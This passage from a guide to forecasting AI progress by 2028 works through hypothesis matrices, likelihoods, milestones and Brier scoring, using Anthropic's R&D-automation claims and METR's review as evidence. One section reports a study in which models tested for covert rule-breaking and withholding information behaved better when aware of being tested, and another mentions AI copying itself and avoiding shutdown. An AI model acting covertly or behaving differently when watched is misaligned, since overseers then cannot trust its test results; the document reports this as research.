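This probably gives the extra benchmarks too little weight. Zhu's figure comes from comparing models of different ages, but the forecaster needs to know how closely benchmarks would move together within a given future. Zhu reports that in Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. With a correlation of 0.48, the five benchmarks count as 1.7 independent ones and takeoff gets 23 percent. The exact correlation makes little difference to the result as long as the forecaster doesn't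 use zero.

A simpler remedy is to allow only one row for each underlying cause. Before adding a row, the forecaster asks whether the cause of an existing row would also explain the new item. If better models explain both benchmark results, the forecaster records the new one in a note beside the existing row. The note is still useful, because a result that five benchmarks agree on is less likely to reflect a fault in one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, so a test of a really different ability might deserve its own row.

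By this rule, rows 1 and 5 of the example are suspect, since both measure how good the latest models are. If ARC-AGI-3 adds no information beyond the ECI, the forecaster should delete row 5, which lowers the probability of takeoff from 19 to 14 percent. If the two rows are independent, 19 percent is right. A fair figure is somewhere in between.

### Letting other people mark the matrix

The forecaster should also check how the result changes when people with other views fill in the cells. For example, a sceptic and someone who expects a late takeoff might accept the rows and the priors but dispute some of the likelihoods.

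The sceptic thinks that Claude leads more research mainly because Anthropic's staff have learned to delegate, and that early gains on a new benchmark come easily. They therefore change row 3 to 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and row 5 to 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. Takeoff's product is now 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.0135, out of a total of 0.1561.

The other person expects AI's contribution to research to feed back into faster progress only late in the period, so they raise takeoff to 0.7 in row 1 and 0.8 in row 2. The product for takeoff becomes 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.0538, out of a total of 0.1569.

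| Who marked the matrix | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 61% | 3% | 17% |
| Sceptic | 9% | 62% | 15% | 14% |
| Person who expects late feedback | 34% | 50% | 2% | 14% |

Both still rank compute-bound progress first, but they disagree widely about takeoff. The ratio of takeoff to compute-bound progress is five times as high in the second person's matrix as in the sceptic's. Row 3 contributes a factor of 1.67 to this gap, row 2 contributes 1.6, row 1 contributes 1.4 and row 5 contributes 1.33, so they would have to settle several rows to agree about takeoff. Their disagreement about plateau comes almost entirely from rows 3 and 5, where the sceptic raised plateau's likelihoods from 0.2 to 0.5.

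The two people also changed different rows, so they could both be right. Accepting all their changes gives takeoff 18 percent and plateau 14 percent. Averaging their results would give takeoff a similar 21 or 22 percent, but plateau only 8 or 9 percent. Averaging here would hide that the two sets of objections are compatible, though it often reduces error, as it did in the tribe problem.

Research could settle some of these cells. For row 3, the sceptic and the others need to know whether AI can lead much more of a company's research without speeding up progress. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic measured the share. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI did the work, and a separate Claude model rated the level of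 automation. Human raters could repeat this for a random sample of tasks from February and August, without knowing which month each came from. If they found a much smaller rise, the sceptic's case would be stronger.

Comparable figures from other companies would help more. If several developers reached 26 percent and their models kept improving at the same speed as before, a high share would clearly be possible without a takeoff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of both the extent of automation and its effect on progress. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to people.

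For row 5, someone could collect the first six months of scores on many earlier benchmarks. This would show how common a rapid early rise is when AI is progressing steadily. It would help less with checking the disputed 0.2 for plateau, since AI has had few recent plateaus.

Rows 1 and 2 are the hardest to settle because they depend on how long a speedup can go on inside a company before outsiders see it. Researchers with access to unreleased models could measure the delay. METR tried something like this at Anthropic after the example's cut-off, but reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and notes that the available information depends almost entirely on what companies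 choose to release.

### Checking for distorted evidence

Heuer puts his check for deception in this step. The analyst imagines planning the deception and considers the planner's motive, opportunity and means, and what the planner could lose or gain. But suspicion can become an excuse for dismissing unwelcome reports, as it did for Tolcott's army analysts. The forecaster should therefore ask the same questions about every row.

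Evidence about AI can mislead even when no one intends it to, so the check has to cover honest mistakes as well as lies. Three sources of distortion to check for are companies that report on themselves, benchmarks that models have trained for, and models that behave differently when tested.

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on self-reporting, in the form of a survey of its own staff, to argue that a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very unlikely. Besides its general doubts about staff surveys, METR (2026) objected that this one had a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected it on the basis of the report alone. A company can thus reach a sound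 conclusion from poor evidence, and a forecaster who sees only the conclusion can't tell how good the evidence was.

Anthropic had the opportunity and the means to distort rows 2 and 3, because it holds the records. It may have had a motive to overstate the speed-up, since investors may like to hear that AI is accelerating its research, but also a motive to understate it, since reporting a doubling could bring unwelcome attention from regulators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside check published after the cut-off, found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

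The forecaster can build this doubt into the likelihood. Suppose that, if a takeoff is coming by 2028, there is a 40 percent chance that progress had not yet doubled by September 2026. In that case Anthropic would certainly report no doubling. If progress had doubled, suppose there is a one-in-six chance that the company would still report no doubling, through error or caution. The likelihood of its statement under takeoff is then

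0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5

This is the original figure. If the chance of such a false report is two in three, the likelihood becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, which is also what the person who expects late feedback chose. So one person can write 0.8 because they think a takeoff would start late, and another because they don't trust Anthropic. Evidence about the company's honesty would change only the second person's estimate.

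SWE-bench Verified is an example of a test that models have trained on. It consists of 500 problems in which a model has to fix a bug in real, publicly available software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had all seen some of the problems or solutions in training. The Gemini model reproduced details of one problem and its official fix when given only the problem's identification number. Developers may not have done this on purpose, since many train models on public code.

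The benchmark could also understate what models can do. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so faulty problems might explain most of the failures that remained when the best score reached 80.9 percent. That score had risen from only 74.9 percent in six months, and a forecaster could easily have entered the slow rise as evidence for a plateau. OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it and estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken too.

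For row 5, the forecaster should ask how easily developers could have trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. If they could have done so very easily, a high score becomes more likely in every future, including plateau. A forecaster with this worry could reasonably use the sceptic's figures for row 5.

The third distortion comes from the models themselves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested OpenAI models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The models' written reasoning often showed that they were aware that they were being tested. This awareness made covert actions less common, so good behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

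None of the rows in the example concerns how safely models behave, so this distortion does not affect the current result. It would matter for the missing row about restraint, because a forecaster might treat good results in safety tests as evidence that governments are less likely to limit training. If models behave worse in use than in tests, an incident could lead to restraint soon after a reassuring report.

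### Marking before the totals are visible

A forecaster who can see the totals while filling in the cells may keep adjusting the cells until the result feels right. To prevent this, the group should agree on the rows, the priors and the method of calculation, and save them in a dated file. Each person then fills in the matrix alone, on a sheet without formulas and preferably in a different row order, and writes a short reason for each figure. Somebody else does the calculation.

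The group can then discuss the cells where people's figures differ most. They should measure disagreement by ratio rather than by subtraction, because the gap between 0.2 and 0.5 (a factor of 2.5) affects the result more than the gap between 0.6 and 0.9 (a factor of 1.5). People may change their figures after the discussion, but they should keep the original figures and record the reason for each change.

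Zhu is a good example of sticking to such a plan. Before the analysis, Zhu predicted that adjusting for release date would lower the main factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9 points. Counting each model once, instead of once per setting, would have lowered it by 24.1 points, but Zhu kept to the main analysis and reported that the prediction had failed.

Hiding the totals won't stop someone who is determined to get a particular answer, since anyone can see that a high figure under takeoff helps takeoff. Other people therefore need to look for signs that the author built the matrix to fit its conclusion:

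- Several rows have the same cause or repeat the same announcement, and they all favour one future.
- The author discounts a source when it contradicts the favoured future but trusts it when it agrees.
- Measurements begin or end at convenient dates, such as the day after a record.
- The favoured future has no low marks, and no row could have given it one.
- There is no list of rejected evidence.
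- The author changed the priors or likelihoods after seeing the totals, always in the same direction.

A matrix filled in honestly can show some of these signs too. In the worked example, rows 1 and 5 share a cause, and restraint has no low marks because no row tests it.

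## Steps 7 and 8: reporting the result and naming what would change it

A matrix is hard to follow for anyone who did not help fill it in, so the analyst's report in step 7 should make sense without it.

A report on the worked example could look like this. Its probabilities are illustrative, as are the likelihoods in the milestones and updates below.

> AI progress will probably stay compute-bound, rising and falling with the supply of computing power, until the end of 2028 (55 percent). There is a 17 percent chance of a takeoff, in which AI does much of the research and progress at least doubles in speed. There is a 15 percent chance of restraint, in which laws, agreements or developers' own decisions cut progress to less than half its recent speed, and a 3 percent chance of a plateau. The other 10 percent covers futures that fit none of these descriptions. The estimates use only what was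 public by 30 September 2026. Compute-bound progress leads mainly because it had the highest prior, and the evidence favours it only slightly over a takeoff. The takeoff figure depends most on two statements from Anthropic. The company said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research in August, which makes a takeoff more likely. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, and adds that outside tests agreed. Leaving out the 26 percent figure would lower takeoff to 9 percent, and leaving out the system card would raise it to 26 percent. A takeoff remains possible because companies may be speeding up with models that the public has not seen. Restraint remains possible because none of the evidence is about laws or pauses, so its 15 percent is little more than a starting guess. The plateau figure would be 16 percent without the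 share of research that Claude leads and the rapid gains on the ARC-AGI-3 test. Anyone whose plans depend on compute-bound progress should have a fallback, because there is a 45 percent chance of something else.

Readers with different priors need the paragraph about the prior, though an analyst may want to leave it out because it makes the evidence look weak.

### Turning the matrix into milestones

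Step 8 is to name the milestones that would change the forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) shows how a careful forecaster can change a forecast without them. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, forecasts when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026 he moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and listed his reasons.

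Some of the reasons were new data, such as METR's results for recent models. But Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold. He had thought AI would need to manage coding tasks that take people three years, and he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may well have been right, but he hadn't said in advance what would change the threshold, so readers can't tell whether he would have raised it for a disappointing model.

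For the takeoff column, the example uses this milestone: "By 30 September 2027, a leading developer reports that it has observed progress at twice its earlier speed for at least six months, and attributes most of the increase to AI." The forecaster estimates the probability of such a report as 0.6 under takeoff, 0.05 under compute-bound progress, 0.01 under plateau and 0.1 under restraint. The probability under takeoff is only 0.6 because a takeoff could begin in late 2027, or a company could keep quiet about it. The probability under compute-bound progress is above zero because one company could speed up without the rest of the field, or could be mistaken.

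If the report appears, the forecaster multiplies each future's current share of the four by its likelihood:

- Takeoff: 0.189 × 0.6 = 0.113
- Compute-bound progress: 0.612 × 0.05 = 0.031
- Plateau: 0.030 × 0.01 = 0.0003
- Restraint: 0.170 × 0.1 = 0.017

The products sum to 0.161, which is also the chance that the milestone will be met. If the milestone is met, takeoff's share rises from 19 percent to 0.113 ÷ 0.161, or 70 percent. If no such report appears, the likelihoods are 0.4, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.9, and its share falls to 9 percent.

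The second outcome is much more likely, so the forecaster should expect to lower the estimate for takeoff, probably a little at a time. If a report is equally likely in each month of the year, the estimate should be down to 14 percent after six months without one. People easily forget this kind of update because no event prompts them to make it.

The two resulting probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must also average out to the starting figure. A 16 percent chance of ending up at 70 percent and an 84 percent chance of ending up at 9 percent average to about 19 percent. A forecaster who finds that both outcomes would make a takeoff more likely has made a mistake.

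The table gives one milestone for each future. The likelihoods are in the order takeoff, compute-bound progress, plateau, restraint. The last column shows how the share of the future in the first column would change.

| Future | Milestone | Deadline | Source | Likelihoods | Change if met / not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | A leading developer reports six months of doubled progress, mostly due to AI | 30 September 2027 | System card, risk report or securities filing | 0.6, 0.05, 0.01, 0.1 | 19% to 70% / 9% |
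| Compute-bound | In 2027, progress and compute growth, each divided by its earlier rate, are within 0.25 of each other | 31 December 2027 | The ECI and the compute estimate chosen in step 1 | 0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.5 | 61% to 77% / 38% |
| Plateau | The best ECI score is still below 172 | 30 June 2027 | Epoch AI's table of scores | 0.03, 0.06, 0.45, 0.3 | 3% to 13% / 2% |
| Restraint | A law, or public commitments by two of the three developers with the best ECI scores, limits the size of training runs for at least six months | 30 June 2027 | The law or the developers' statements | 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.5 | 17% to 63% / 10% |

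The threshold for the plateau milestone is based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 in September 2026. At 15 points a year, the record would reach about 178 by the end of June 2027. A threshold of 176 would be too close to 178, because the scores can easily be off by three points.

Meeting the plateau milestone would raise the probability of restraint more than that of plateau. Restraint would rise to 48 percent, because it starts with a much larger share of the probability and would also hold scores down. The forecaster would then have to find out why progress had slowed, and the restraint milestone would help with that.

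That milestone requires an actual limit because calls for one are already common. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. If support alone met the milestone, the probability of restraint would rise to 63 percent before anyone had trained a smaller model.

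### Choosing milestones worth watching

Analysts can also give their milestones to forecasters as questions. Stebbins and colleagues at RAND recommended this kind of combination in May 2026. ACH is well suited to it because the matrix shows which observations would separate the hypotheses, and forecasters can then estimate how likely those observations are.

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026), a joint publication by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a fuller procedure. A team writes scenarios, identifies the forces behind them and the signs that would reveal those forces, and turns the signs into questions with clear answers. It keeps the most informative questions and uses the forecasts to update the scenarios. When an answer contradicts one of the scenarios' main assumptions, the team reconsiders the scenarios themselves.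 A forecaster with an ACH matrix should likewise reconsider the hypotheses if, for instance, progress doubled because of a human discovery that none of them covers.

The team judges how informative a question is by its value of information, which measures how much the answer is expected to change a forecast. This depends on both how likely each answer is and how much it would change the forecast. Suppose the milestone is "an AI system designs and trains its successor without human help by September 2027", with likelihoods of 0.05 under takeoff, 0.001 under compute-bound progress and under restraint, and 0 under plateau. Meeting it would raise the probability of takeoff to 92 percent. But there is only about a 1 percent chance of that, so the answer would move the estimate for takeoff by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The less dramatic takeoff milestone in the table would move it by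 an average of 17 points.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested whether interviews produce more informative questions than forecasting platforms do. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent forecasting record. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would significantly change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions.

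Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the extinction risk. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two platforms. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 they were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

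These scores depend on the superforecasters' own predictions of how they would change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether those predictions are right. The platform questions were also a weak comparison, because people answer them out of interest in the subjects and nobody had chosen them for what they reveal about extinction. The study therefore shows that asking for informative questions helps, but it is less clear that getting them requires long interviews.

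Even the best questions provided little information. The highest-scoring one, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, provided 6.3 percent of the maximum possible, and the best platform question provided 0.28 percent. Informative questions should be easier to find for forecasts about the end of 2028 than for forecasts of extinction by 2100, but a team shouldn't expect one milestone to settle the forecast.

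McCaslin and colleagues also found their method resource-intensive, and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. A small team can copy the useful part by asking each member what they could learn by the end of 2027 that would most change their estimate.

### A real new row, from November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out after the example's cut-off, so it can show how to add a row: "On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI."

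METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

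METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which favours takeoff over compute-bound progress. But the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index favours easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

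Even if METR is right, this isn't yet a takeoff by the example's definition, which compares progress with the average for the two years to September 2026. That average includes most of Anthropic's faster year. If the company's speed was 1 in the first year and 1.9 in the second, the average is 1.45, and double that is 2.9.

The example gives the new row likelihoods of 0.6 under takeoff, 0.3 under compute-bound progress, 0.15 under plateau and 0.4 under restraint:

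| | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before METR's report | 19% | 61% | 3% | 17% |
| After it | 31% | 50% | 1% | 18% |

A sceptic who thinks one company's speedup is weak evidence about the whole field might choose 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.45, which puts the probability of takeoff at 22 percent. Someone who thinks such a finding would be rare unless a takeoff were coming might choose 0.8, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.4, which puts it at 44 percent.

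Five days after METR's report, Anthropic nearly met the takeoff milestone. In a securities filing on 10 November, it announced that it had reached its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. However, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The filing did not specify the future models or how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them.

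The milestone in the example requires the developer to have observed a doubling, so it hasn't been met yet. If the forecaster had worded it as "Anthropic says it has reached its doubling threshold", the filing would have met the milestone and raised the probability of takeoff from 19 to 70 percent, based on a forecast that outsiders can't examine.

"Attributable to AI" also needs a careful definition. According to Zinner, Anthropic's policy requires total progress to double and AI to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the increase. By METR's figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), so a stricter reader could deny that AI had doubled it. The example's milestone follows Anthropic's looser reading, except that AI must account for most of the increase.

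The filing doesn't need its own row, because Anthropic probably based its decision on much of the same internal data that METR examined. But METR's report changes the likelihoods for the milestone, because a developer that outsiders have already found to be moving at nearly double speed is more likely to report a doubling under every hypothesis. If the new likelihoods are 0.8, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.4, meeting the milestone would raise the probability of takeoff from 31 to 55 percent. With the old likelihoods, it would rise to 81 percent, largely because the forecaster would be counting the same acceleration twice.

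The forecaster should revise the likelihoods before Anthropic publishes its own analysis, because anyone who waits could choose likelihoods that fit its findings. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on 5 November that the company would publish the analysis in the coming weeks, as ETV Bharat reported.

### Sharing a matrix with people who disagree

An earlier FRI project gives some idea of how much a shared matrix can reduce disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics about the danger from AI, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read, argued and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

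The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried experts' median fell from 25 to 20 percent, but the discussions didn't account for all of the change. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had been paying more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well, since each group could summarise the other's arguments.

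One of the best questions the researchers found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the worried experts and the sceptics. The two groups also mostly wanted to know different things. The worried experts' best questions tended to be about whether researchers could make AI share human aims, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power.

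A team with a shared matrix should therefore collect milestones from both sides, and shouldn't treat agreement as the test of success. People can agree about every likelihood and still move further apart. Suppose both groups think a new piece of evidence is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, the sceptics' probability of catastrophe rises from 0.12 to 1.2 percent and the worried experts' from 20 to 71 percent, so the gap grows from about 20 percentage points to 70.

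The team should list each person's priors and results separately beside the shared rows, because an average of 36 percent would match neither group's view. Forecasts of AI progress by 2028 may be easier to reconcile than forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, since people will learn the outcome soon and can check several milestones on the way.

### Scoring the forecast afterwards

When the period ends, the forecaster can calculate a Brier score. Each future that happened counts as 1 and each that didn't counts as 0. The forecaster subtracts these values from the probabilities, squares the differences and adds up the squares. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

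If compute-bound progress happens, the model report scores

(0.17 − 0)² + (0.55 − 1)² + (0.03 − 0)² + (0.15 − 0)² + (0.10 − 0)² = 0.26

Someone who gave each of the five possibilities 20 percent would score 0.80 whatever happened. If a takeoff happens instead, the report scores 1.02, which is worse than the equal split. Even a good forecaster who says 55 percent will be wrong 45 percent of the time, so one result reveals little about skill. The four milestones, all with deadlines in 2027, provide more forecasts to score.

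Scoring the priors as well shows whether the matrix helped. With 10 percent kept for unnamed futures, the priors alone would score 0.45 if compute-bound progress happens. In that case, the matrix would have improved the score by 0.19, mostly by lowering the probability of a plateau.

The AI Futures Project has graded part of *AI 2027*. The story did not give probabilities for individual events, so the group compared the pace of real events with the pace in the story. Its method was to write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events were roughly on track, and speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

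The individual results varied a lot. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

The overall grade also depended on how the group combined these results. It sorted the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75 percent, and their median was 84 percent. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on pace, and the group didn't want one subject to count so heavily. That is sensible, but a forecaster who chooses the method before seeing results doesn't have to defend the choice afterwards.

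In August 2026 the group graded the story again and found that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The two grades aren't directly comparable, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks. The biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey chosen to measure this showed no increase. AI seemed much more prominent to the group, which wondered whether it should have picked a better measure. Forecasters will often doubt their measure after a miss, but they should still record the miss under the original measure and use the better one for the next forecast.

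Scoring only one kind of prediction can also mislead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which people forecast several measures of AI progress for 2025. The AI Futures Project notes that respondents expected a best score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual best was 81 percent. But they expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Whether they seem to have overestimated or underestimated AI progress therefore depends on which of these forecasts is scored.
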